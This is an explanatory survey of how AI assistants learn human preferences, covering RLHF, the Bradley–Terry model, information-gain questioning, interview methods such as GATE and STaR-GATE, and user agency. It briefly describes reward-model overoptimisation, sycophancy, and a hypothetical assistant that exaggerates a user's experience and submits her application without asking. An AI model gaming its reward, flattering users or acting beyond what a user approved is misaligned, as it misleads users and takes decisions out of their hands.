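# Interactive Elicitation of Human Preferences for Training AI, and the Preservation of User Agency

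## How AI systems are trained on human preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. A company first trains such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and much of this stage uses people's preferences. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or response above another, whether they state it, show it in their behaviour or form it on the spot. Developers rely on preferences because nobody knows how to write a formula for a tactful email, but most people can tell which of two emails is more tactful.

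Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by giving them questions, comparisons or options to respond to. In standard practice, the people who respond are mostly paid raters, and the assistant's eventual users play a small part. Researchers have proposed several ways to involve users more, by having the assistant ask questions, write drafts and revise them as the work goes on. They disagree about how to do this, partly because an assistant that learns a great deal about what someone wants can also more easily start deciding it for them.

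### Origins in games and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. This suits a game with a score, but it is much harder to apply to a robot scrambling an egg, because someone would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people's judgments instead of writing it by hand. Others had tried this on small problems, but this team made it work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The system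 fitted a reward function to the answers as they came in, while the program trained on the latest version. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand.

The central idea carried over to language mostly unchanged, even though writing a covering letter is very different from doing a backflip. When nobody can write down the reward, researchers fit one to people's choices instead.

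### The pipeline, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written requests. Their model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT, and their recipe is the textbook version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Four steps followed:

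1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine of them.
2. A rater ranks the responses. The team breaks the ranking into pairs, so that nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons.
3. The team trains a second model, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, which should be higher for the response that a rater would pick.
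4. The assistant practises on further prompts with no human present. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

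Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the chance that the rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The chance depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

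Training applies the rule in reverse, inferring scores from choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss, so an unexpected choice changes them more than an expected one.

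Step 4 has a weakness, which is that the reward model only approximates the raters. An assistant that trains hard enough against it may produce responses that score well and that no rater would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

training signal = r(response) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The starting model is the one trained to imitate the contractors, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the assistant close to that model.

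The method spread because it produced outputs that raters preferred and took little additional computing. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

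### The practice in 2026

Preference comparisons are still used, but now alongside rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge, often a language model, uses to score each response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes these as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check. Comparisons are used through RLHF or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its rubric-based scorer averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, against 84.3 for the strongest open reward model that gives each response a single number, though the developers were testing their own system. The benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences, so people's comparisons are still used to evaluate scorers even where they are no longer the direct training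 signal.

Companies disclose little about the mix of human and AI comparisons they use in training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed at behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values the company wants the model to have. The card also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models, and that a fairly small contract for such data costs about $500,000. Developers also use AI models instead of people to make comparisons. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of each kind of data goes into the latest assistants.

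### What the pipeline leaves out

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors ranked the responses and had to infer from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. Someone who types "make this sound better" above a letter may know whether better means warmer or shorter, but the rater doesn't and can't ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the training also reflects other people's preferences. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, and the customers were often businesses building their own products. A business may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

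Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The case for separating the two roles is that combining them may encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

The responses that raters compare are also chosen in advance. InstructGPT's raters received a prompt with a batch of responses and ranked them, whether or not the ranking would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. But the method can also select comparisons based on that uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this selection rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

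A preference label also omits the rater's reasons. One rater may prefer A because B contains an error, and another because B is rude, but both produce the same data point. InstructGPT's raters also filled in a form marking problems such as invented facts or a missed constraint, but the formula for training the reward model includes only which response won. Training tends to discard the strength of a preference too. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters answered on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, and the developers then reduced each answer to a binary signal for training.

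Finally, everyone shares one reward model. Suppose that 60% of raters always want the long answer and 40% always want the short one. Bradley–Terry fits a gap of about 0.4 in favour of the long answer, which corresponds to a 60% chance of a rater choosing it. It would fit the same gap if every rater chose the long answer six times in ten. The scores therefore don't show whether two groups of raters disagree or all raters are undecided, and in both cases training moves the assistant towards longer answers for everyone.

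It is hard to say how much disagreement between raters matters in practice. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but to limit costs, most comparisons were labelled by only one person, so much of the disagreement never appeared in the data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four groups of raters and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so one reward model does seem to work across these raters. But the raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who had all passed the same screening test. The result probably doesn't extend to everyone who now uses an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that different groups could adjust to their own preferences.

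Another kind of limit is that each round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ended after one prompt and one response. If the model asked a clarifying question, the reward model scored the question only as a reply to that prompt, so the reward didn't account for how much asking might have improved the next answer.

### How users make themselves heard

For example, a nurse who asks an assistant to help her apply for a job as a ward manager can affect what it does in roughly four ways.

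A user can click thumbs down on the first draft of a letter. This takes a second, but the developer learns only that something was wrong, and the click usually does nothing to improve the letter. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists thumbs and feedback buttons among the sources of user data that the company may use in training.

A user can also edit the response. If she replaces "visionary leader" with the number of staff she has supervised, she shows both what was wrong and what should replace it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters might edit responses or criticise them in words, since comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient signal. Such written feedback is harder to collect, and according to Lambert, developers have explored it in much less detail than comparisons.

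A user can also express her preferences by answering questions. For example, an assistant helping her write a letter to a hospital might ask whether the hospital already knows her, and learn that she has worked there for six years. That fact changes the whole letter, and no number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would have revealed it. Answering questions takes time, however, and a bad question wastes it.

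A user can also reveal her preferences through what she does, for example by copying the second paragraph of a response into her own document and ignoring the rest. Similarly, image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures, and the companies train on which one the user selected. This takes no extra effort from the user, but her behaviour is ambiguous. She may have copied the second paragraph because it was good, or because she was in a hurry.

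### What it means to stay in charge

User agency is a person's capacity to form their own goals, act on them, and understand and correct what is done on their behalf. This working definition has three parts: a say in the task, in their own goals, and in the assistant's picture of them.

Having a say over the task means the nurse decides what the letter claims about her, whether the assistant also edits her CV, and when the application is sent. If the assistant exaggerates her experience to match the advertisement and submits the application without asking her, she loses some of that say, even if she gets the interview.

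She may not be sure that she wants to give up nursing patients to manage rotas and budgets. An assistant that assumes she wants the job can write an excellent letter for a post she will regret, and one that has concluded she should be more ambitious can talk her into it. Having a say over her goals means having room to work out what she wants and to change her mind halfway through.

An assistant's user model is whatever it represents about a user in stored notes or in its internal state. Suppose the assistant has kept a note from an earlier conversation that a user lacks confidence, and it now softens every claim in her letter. She can correct this only if she can find and change the note.

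These three can differ. The letter may be exactly what she asked for even though the goal behind it was never really hers, and a reward model trained on rankings of letters would give it a high score. The scoring rule also assumes that her preferences stay stable long enough to measure. Lambert disputes this in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, arguing that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and on how someone frames the choice.

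Researchers have reached four different conclusions about what an assistant should do for someone like her. Some think she already has preferences about the letter, which the assistant should find by asking a few well-chosen questions. Others think she will form many of her preferences while reading and changing drafts, so the assistant can't learn them by asking at the start. A third group wants to train assistants over long conversations with simulated people and reward them for how the whole conversation turns out. A fourth group thinks the assistant should support what she is able to do, including writing the next application without it.

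## Choosing which question to ask

If the nurse already has preferences about her letter, an assistant can treat them as an unknown quantity and try to measure them. Every query (a question or comparison used to learn a person's preferences) takes some of her time, so the assistant should choose the queries that will teach it most. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure, before running an experiment, how much a scientist should expect to learn from it. Researchers now apply the same measure to questions.

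### Expected information gain

The assistant begins with a prior, which is a probability for each thing the user might want. When she answers a question, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(type | answer) = P(answer | type) × P(type) / P(answer)

A "type" is one hypothesis about the user, and P(answer | type) is the chance that a user of that type would give that answer. After the user answers, the types under which that answer was likely become more probable, and the others less so.

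To compare questions before asking any of them, the assistant also needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the types and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in entropy that its answer would bring:

EIG(question) = H(type) − Σ P(answer) × H(type | answer)

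Suppose the nurse has one of four equally likely reasons for applying to be a ward manager: better pay, a shorter commute, a step up in her career, or getting away from her present manager. The assistant then has 2 bits of uncertainty about her reason. "Is it for a practical reason, such as pay or commuting?" splits the reasons two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely reasons, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question provides 1 bit of information. "Is it to get away from your manager?" splits them one and three. A yes identifies the reason but has only a 25% chance, and a no leaves three reasons, or 1.58 bits. On average, 1.19 bits of uncertainty remain, so this question provides only 0.81 bits of information.

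People also misread questions and click the wrong button. If 10% of answers are wrong, a yes to the practical question raises pay and commuting from 25% to 45% each, and the other two reasons keep 5% each. The yields fall to 0.53 and 0.41 bits. An equivalent form of the formula makes this easier to see:

EIG(question) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | type)

H(answer) is the assistant's uncertainty about what she will answer. The average subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew her reason. With a 10% error rate, this average is 0.47 bits for both questions. H(answer) is 1 bit for the even question and 0.88 bits for the uneven one, so subtracting the average leaves 0.53 and 0.41 bits.

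### When the less informative question is worth more

Information gain gives equal weight to every bit of uncertainty removed, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose her reason affects only one decision about the letter, whether to name her present manager as a referee. On a scale of 0 to 10, naming the manager is worth 10 to her if she has any of the first three reasons and 4 if she wants to get away. Leaving the manager out is worth 5 in the first three cases and 8 in the last. If the assistant asks nothing, it should name the manager, for an expected value of 8.5.

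If she says no to the practical question, the chance that she wants to get away rises to 50%, but naming the manager is still worth 7 on average, against 6.5 for leaving the manager out. The assistant would write the same letter after either answer, so the question is worth nothing even though it yields a full bit of information. The question about the manager can change the letter. One time in four she says yes, the assistant leaves the manager out, and she gets 8 instead of 4. This makes the question worth 1 point on average, or about half a point if 10% of answers are wrong.

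This quantity, the value of information, is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer minus the expected value of the best action without it. Most of the research below maximises information gain instead. Calculating the value of information requires estimating how good each action would be for each type of user, and those estimates change with the task, whereas information gain requires only the probabilities. Maximising information gain seems reasonable for an assistant that is learning about someone in general, but less so for one that only needs to write one letter.

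### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Even a useful question has to compete with going ahead or leaving the user alone. An early treatment of this choice dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message she opened, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut then compared expected utilities:

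EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, and the program picks the option with the highest. Here is a set of invented utilities:

| | She wants a meeting | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Program schedules it | 1 | 0 |
| Program asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Program does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing when p is below 22%, ask when p is between 22% and 89%, and act when p is above 89%. If it couldn't ask, it should act when p is above 56% and do nothing when p is below that.

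The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that going without wanted help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. The threshold also rises when a wrong action would do more harm. Submitting the nurse's job application against her wishes might be worth −10 on the same scale, in which case the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure that she wants it submitted.

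Under this framework, a program can act without permission more often when the user is busy. Suppose the nurse is concentrating, and the value of an unwanted question falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Asking is now best only between 42% and 83%, so the program asks her less and acts without asking more often, unless the designer also lowers the value of an unwanted action. LookOut's users could protect themselves to some extent by setting the utilities or the two thresholds, or by having the program act only when they clicked on it. When LookOut couldn't identify a day for the meeting, it showed a whole week of the calendar instead of guessing.

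### From simulated cars to language models

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program generate pairs of trajectories for a simulated car. A person said which trajectory was better, and the program revised its estimate of the reward function behind the choice. It chose pairs by "volume removal". Each answer reduces the weight on hypotheses about the reward function that fit the answer badly, and the program looks for the pair that should remove the most weight. In simulation, this method learned the reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't generate them.

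Two years later, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed a flaw in that rule. If the program shows a user the same trajectory twice, she picks either copy with probability one half. Every hypothesis then loses half its weight, which is the largest expected removal possible, but the relative weights stay the same, so the program has learned nothing. Near-identical options cause a milder version of the problem. A robot learning which speed its owner prefers, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. That question splits the range in half, but she can't tell the two speeds apart. Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the user's own uncertainty about the answer.

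Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people with two simulated tasks and on 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the program had learned from those questions. The researchers also proved a bound for the greedy method, which chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. With a finite set of possible questions and no sampling error, it gathers at least 90% as much information as the best possible sequence after about 2.3 times as many questions.

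These robots compared options that researchers had already described with numerical features. With language models, researchers could apply the same mathematics to ordinary sentences. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) did this for online shopping. In each of its 150 tasks, a user wanted one of ten products of the same kind, such as phone cases. GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged which answers would be consistent with each product. The algorithm then calculated which question would leave the least entropy. After three questions, it found the right product more often than ordinary prompting did after four.

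That saving is close to the maximum possible, since identifying one of ten equally likely products takes 3.3 bits and a yes/no question yields at most one. But GPT-4 also played the shoppers, so the model answering the questions probably understood them the same way as the model that wrote and interpreted them. The algorithm also did not allow for wrong answers, so a single one would permanently rule out the right product.

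*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called OPEN on people, by predicting which news articles they would choose to read. GPT-4 listed ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate statistical model kept a probability distribution over how much the user cared about each feature, and used the Bradley–Terry rule to model the user's choices between articles. Every question compared two imaginary articles with two features each. This allowed only 990 comparisons, so OPEN could search them all for the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then wrote that comparison in plain English, with an example of each article.

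Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Each of the six conditions had between 39 and 48 participants. Systems scored higher for improving their predictions early in the conversation as well as by the end. OPEN's comparisons did better than those GPT-4 chose for itself. Given the same answers, OPEN's statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Predictions were significantly worse when participants saw the comparisons as raw lists of features, without GPT-4's wording.

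The comparison with open-ended questioning is less clear. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did much better than both kinds of pairwise comparison. OPEN did best overall only because it had a better prediction method, which couldn't use free-text answers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), the work on open-ended questioning that OPEN builds on, had suggested adding explicit measures of uncertainty.

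*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removed the fixed list of features. At each turn, a language model writes a varied set of hypotheses, discards those that contradict earlier answers, and proposes questions. The system then asks the question with the highest estimated gain. In Twenty Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over ordinary prompting. In the paper's example of the scoring, the system is trying to identify a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European scores 0.80 bits, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01, because even someone who knew who he was would have to guess. The paper also reports better film recommendations, including when the model predicting the answers differed from the one giving them.

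All this calculation requires running the language model many times before each question. To avoid that, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues trained models to ask good questions directly, with expected information gain as part of the reward (*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, 2026). Their method needs less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that BED-LLM does when run, and it beat BED-LLM in two of four settings. It more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at Twenty Questions, but added only 4.2 and 1.8 points in the two categories they tested with a 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also got better at gathering information for medical diagnoses, which it hadn't trained on.

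Rewarding information gain alone wasn't enough. In early trials the models rarely made a specific guess, so Hartmann and colleagues added a reward for identifying the answer and at first trained the models on that reward alone. An assistant has the same problem if it keeps asking about the letter after it knows enough to write it.

Another language model gave the answers in this study too, so OPEN's experiment remains the best evidence here that the mathematics helps a language model learn what people prefer. That experiment covers only one domain and used GPT-4. None of these studies tests a frontier model from 2026, which may ask better questions without help.

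### Where the assumptions can fail

The method can only find preferences that are among its hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says. If the nurse is applying because her ward is about to close, the assistant in the example will become more confident in one of four wrong reasons. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN's ten features were fixed and suggest that a later version could add features when its uncertainty grows. Generating new hypotheses at each turn helps, but Choudhury and colleagues found that language models put most of their probability on a few possibilities, even after careful prompting. Such a list is most likely to miss people with unusual wishes. Like the scoring rule for reward models, the method assumes that the user's preferences stay stable. In the robot study, participants ranked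 the features before they began, to encourage consistent answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who haven't yet made up their minds.

A correct model of human error matters just as much. Suppose the assistant assumes that 10% of answers are wrong when the real figure is 30%. It asks the practical question twice, in different words, and gets a yes both times. It should be 84% sure that the nurse's reason is practical, but it will be 99% sure. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If the nurse doesn't want to admit that she is escaping her manager, she will deny it every time the assistant asks, and each denial will make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

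The Bradley–Terry rule and its extension to more than two options model human error by assuming that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the rule comes from econometrics, where people choose between separate options, and that it fits less well when options vary continuously, as a robot's possible movements do. If three options are equally good and two of them are nearly identical, the standard rule gives each a one-third chance, but someone who treats the similar two as a single option would pick the other option half the time. The 2020 model groups similar movements together, and it explained people's behaviour better in a user study. Bıyık and colleagues say that their own approach is only as good as its model of the person answering.

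Answering questions also has to take little of the user's time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when the best remaining question scores below zero. This requires deciding how many bits of information justify a given amount of a person's time or effort, which the theory doesn't specify. OPEN's participants found its questions no more mentally demanding than the alternatives, but they had agreed to spend five minutes answering questions for pay. The nurse came for a letter, and she may stop answering well before the best remaining question scores below zero.

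## Language models that interview the user

A language model can also interview a person without using a fixed list of features or calculating expected information gain. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, whose final version appeared in 2025, introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation (GATE). It needs only two kinds of prompt. The first contains a description of the task, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. After the interview, the second provides the transcript and a new case, such as an article the person hasn't seen, and the model estimates the probability that she would want to read it.

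The older methods each lack something. Someone who writes a prompt can say whatever she likes, but nobody asks her a follow-up question. In active learning, an algorithm picks each new example in light of her earlier answers, but she can reply only with a label. GATE allows both follow-up questions and free replies. The researchers express the goal as minimising a weighted sum:

α × cost of answering + β × error in the predictions

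The number of words a user types might measure her effort, and the error is the difference between the model's predictions and her decisions. In the experiments, every participant had five minutes, so the researchers could compare the predictions alone.

They tested three styles of interview. The model either invented cases for the person to judge (such as an article on fusion cuisine), asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions about topics such as their hobbies and why they enjoy them. They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself, or focused on the latest reply and lost track of the task.

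### The experiments with people

The researchers registered their analysis in advance and recruited 388 English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and from university computer science programmes. Each person used one method on one task and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 asked the questions and predicted the judgments. Each combination of task and method had 19 to 31 participants.

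| Task | Test cases | Alternatives to the interview | Result for open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles the person wants to read | 16 articles | Written prompt, labelling random articles, active learning | Significantly better than all three |
| When it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations | Written prompt | No significant difference |
| What a valid email address looks like | 54 addresses | Written prompt | Significantly better |

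The score is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a yes at 80%, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when the person says no. The researchers tracked how far this score rose during the interview and took the area under the curve, which favors methods that raise the score early. In a five-minute interview, a method that gains 0.1 over the first minute and stays there gets 0.45, while one that climbs steadily to 0.1 over the full five minutes gets 0.25.

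Speed seems to explain part of GATE's advantage. When the researchers compared only the final predictions after five minutes, the interviews still tended to do better, but the difference was not always significant. The paper shows the size of the gains only in charts.

The email result is also weaker than it looks in the table. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written prompts did, but not significantly better than asking nothing. Written prompts led to slightly worse predictions than asking nothing, perhaps because some people misdescribed their own views. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

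Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. They also said that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of, more so when the questions were about bread or email addresses than about articles. In one transcript in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, for example, the model asked whether someone who can afford bread may steal it because the shop is closed, a case that a person writing a prompt about hunger and theft might never think of. The participant said no, because that would mean damaging the shop.

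People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

### Training a model to ask

GPT-4 asked questions in these experiments because the researchers prompted it to. Without such a prompt, assistants often respond to an ambiguous request by guessing what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants guess because raters judge only the next reply, before they can see whether a question leads to a better answer.

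They therefore label each reply by what happens afterwards. Their data consists of short factual questions, many with several acceptable answers. For each acceptable answer, a language model plays a user who wants that answer and responds to the assistant's clarifying question, and the assistant then gives its final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of these users who get the answer they want. A direct answer's score is the share of users for whom it is right. The direct answer is preferred in a tie, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

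Suppose two people ask who won the football championship, and one means American football and the other soccer. Any single answer scores at most 50%. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy both people and score 100%, so training favours asking. If both meant soccer, a correct direct answer would also score 100%, and the direct answer is preferred when scores tie.

The team trained three small open models on these labels with DPO and measured their F1, which is higher when a model covers more of the answers users wanted and adds fewer wrong ones. Llama 3 8B scored 36.5, compared with 30.9 when an ordinary reward model ranked the clarifying questions and 24.8 when the model always answered directly. The gains over the ordinary reward model were 4.5 points for Llama 2 and 4.4 for Gemma.

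Those models asked the user a question every time. Zhang and her colleagues' method helped much less when models could choose whether to ask. Llama 2 answered 44% of the questions without asking anything first and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random, and 32.8 when it always asked. It had learned a little about when to ask, but it lost most of the benefit of asking.

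The benefit of asking may be partly an artefact of using simulated users who knew the answers. On questions with only one accepted answer, where there was supposedly nothing to clarify, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. They discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, which a real person asking a factual question usually can't do.

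A letter or a recipe has no short correct answer to check against. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used a reference response instead. They built 25,500 combinations from 550 requests and 110 invented people, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and a description of the person making it, and writes an ideal response for that person.
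2. The model in training sees only the request. It interviews another model playing the person, for up to three turns, and does this ten times.
3. The researchers calculate how probable the original, untrained model would find the ideal response after each conversation. They keep the conversation with the highest probability.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the questions from that conversation and on a response written after it, then repeat the process with the new version.

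The score in step 3 is:

score(conversation) = log P(ideal response | request, conversation)

If the nurse's ideal letter mentions her six years at the hospital, a question that brings out this fact makes the letter more probable, so a conversation with that question scores higher.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's 72% of the time. The best win rates were 65% and 62% when two other models played the users. Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the untrained model wrote responses based on the trained model's interviews, the win rate was 57% after two rounds and 50%, no better than chance, after three. Andukuri's team thinks this is because the untrained model had never learned to use the information from an interview. Training on the questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer, and training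 on GPT-4's ideal responses taught it to state things the user had never told it.

The ideal responses are questionable. One of the invented people is Zara, an astrophysicist who exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. In its ideal response about her job interview, GPT-4 advises her to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". Finding out about the letters is therefore useful under this scoring rule, though a real applicant would probably not want them in her interview advice. The ideal response also became more probable over the rounds when the answers came from the wrong person, which fits a later criticism that the method's questions are generic. It was still much less probable than with the right person's answers.

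STaR-GATE learns only from the best of the ten conversations, while *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also learns from the worst. It uses DPO to make the model more likely to ask the questions from the best conversation and less likely to ask those from the worst, and it trains on the final responses in the same way. A Mistral model trained with TO-GATE beat the untrained version 83.15% of the time, compared with 73.83% for STaR-GATE. The difference was smaller with Gemma, at 81.50% against 77.76%.

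GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, and it tended to favour whichever response came first. STaR-GATE's Mistral model won 82% of the time when its response came first and 66% when it came second, a bigger gap than the one between the two methods. Dou and Liu averaged over both orders to remove this bias. They also found that after the second round, the questions kept improving by the log-probability measure, but the final responses didn't improve consistently.

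These three training studies used only simulated users, so they don't show that real people would find the questions worth answering. When the GATE researchers simulated their own participants, the results generally predicted which methods worked for people on the article and email tasks, but not on moral reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' method also looks only one exchange ahead, whereas later systems such as CollabLLM base rewards on longer stretches of conversation.

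### How often to ask

Even a useful question can annoy a user who wanted the assistant to keep working. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 preferences about how an assistant works, separate from what it produces. A user may want to confirm every action, approve a group of related actions once, or confirm nothing. She may want clarifying questions all together or one at a time, and she may want the assistant to stop when something fails or continue with the rest.

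In a test of whether assistants can adapt, GPT-4.1 played users who each had one of these preferences, with instructions to act on it but never state it. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, worked on 283 tasks for these users. In one condition, the models also received an earlier conversation showing how the user reacted, and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. The same four models then rated, on a five-point scale, how well the assistant matched the user's preference. The average rating was 3.28 without the earlier conversation and added instructions, and 3.88 with them. The gains ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the conversation and the instructions were added together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

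The researchers assigned these preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are among real people. It also gave each user a single setting, but the nurse may be happy for the assistant to reformat her CV without asking and still want to approve the application before it is sent. A wrong guess about whether she wants to approve it is harder to correct than a wrong guess about her favourite tone, because she will see the tone in the draft.

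### Where the answers go

In GATE, a person's answers are put in the model's prompt, and the model's weights don't change. If someone deletes the transcript, the model no longer has the answers, and if they correct a line, later predictions can take the correction into account.

STaR-GATE fine-tunes a language model on its interviews with simulated users. The loss excludes the users' replies, so the model learns to ask questions and write responses without learning to imitate the users. The training is meant to teach a general habit of asking questions and using the answers, so the model still has to ask each new user what she wants.

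*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes that interviews can also supply a training target for everyone. A language model interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an assistant should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. It tried to get past people's opinions to what they would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation, and summarised this on a "values card". Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser.

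The participants' judgments form a moral graph, in which the points are values and each arrow leads to the value that people considered wiser in a given context. A developer could train a model towards the values judged wiser, though the researchers did not do this themselves. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

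This gives someone with an unusual but persuasive view more influence than a majority vote would. But it depends on a language model's summary of what she said. The card may express her view more clearly than she did, or replace it with a more polished one that she is happy to accept. Approval ratings could be high in either case.

### Whether to rely on the answers

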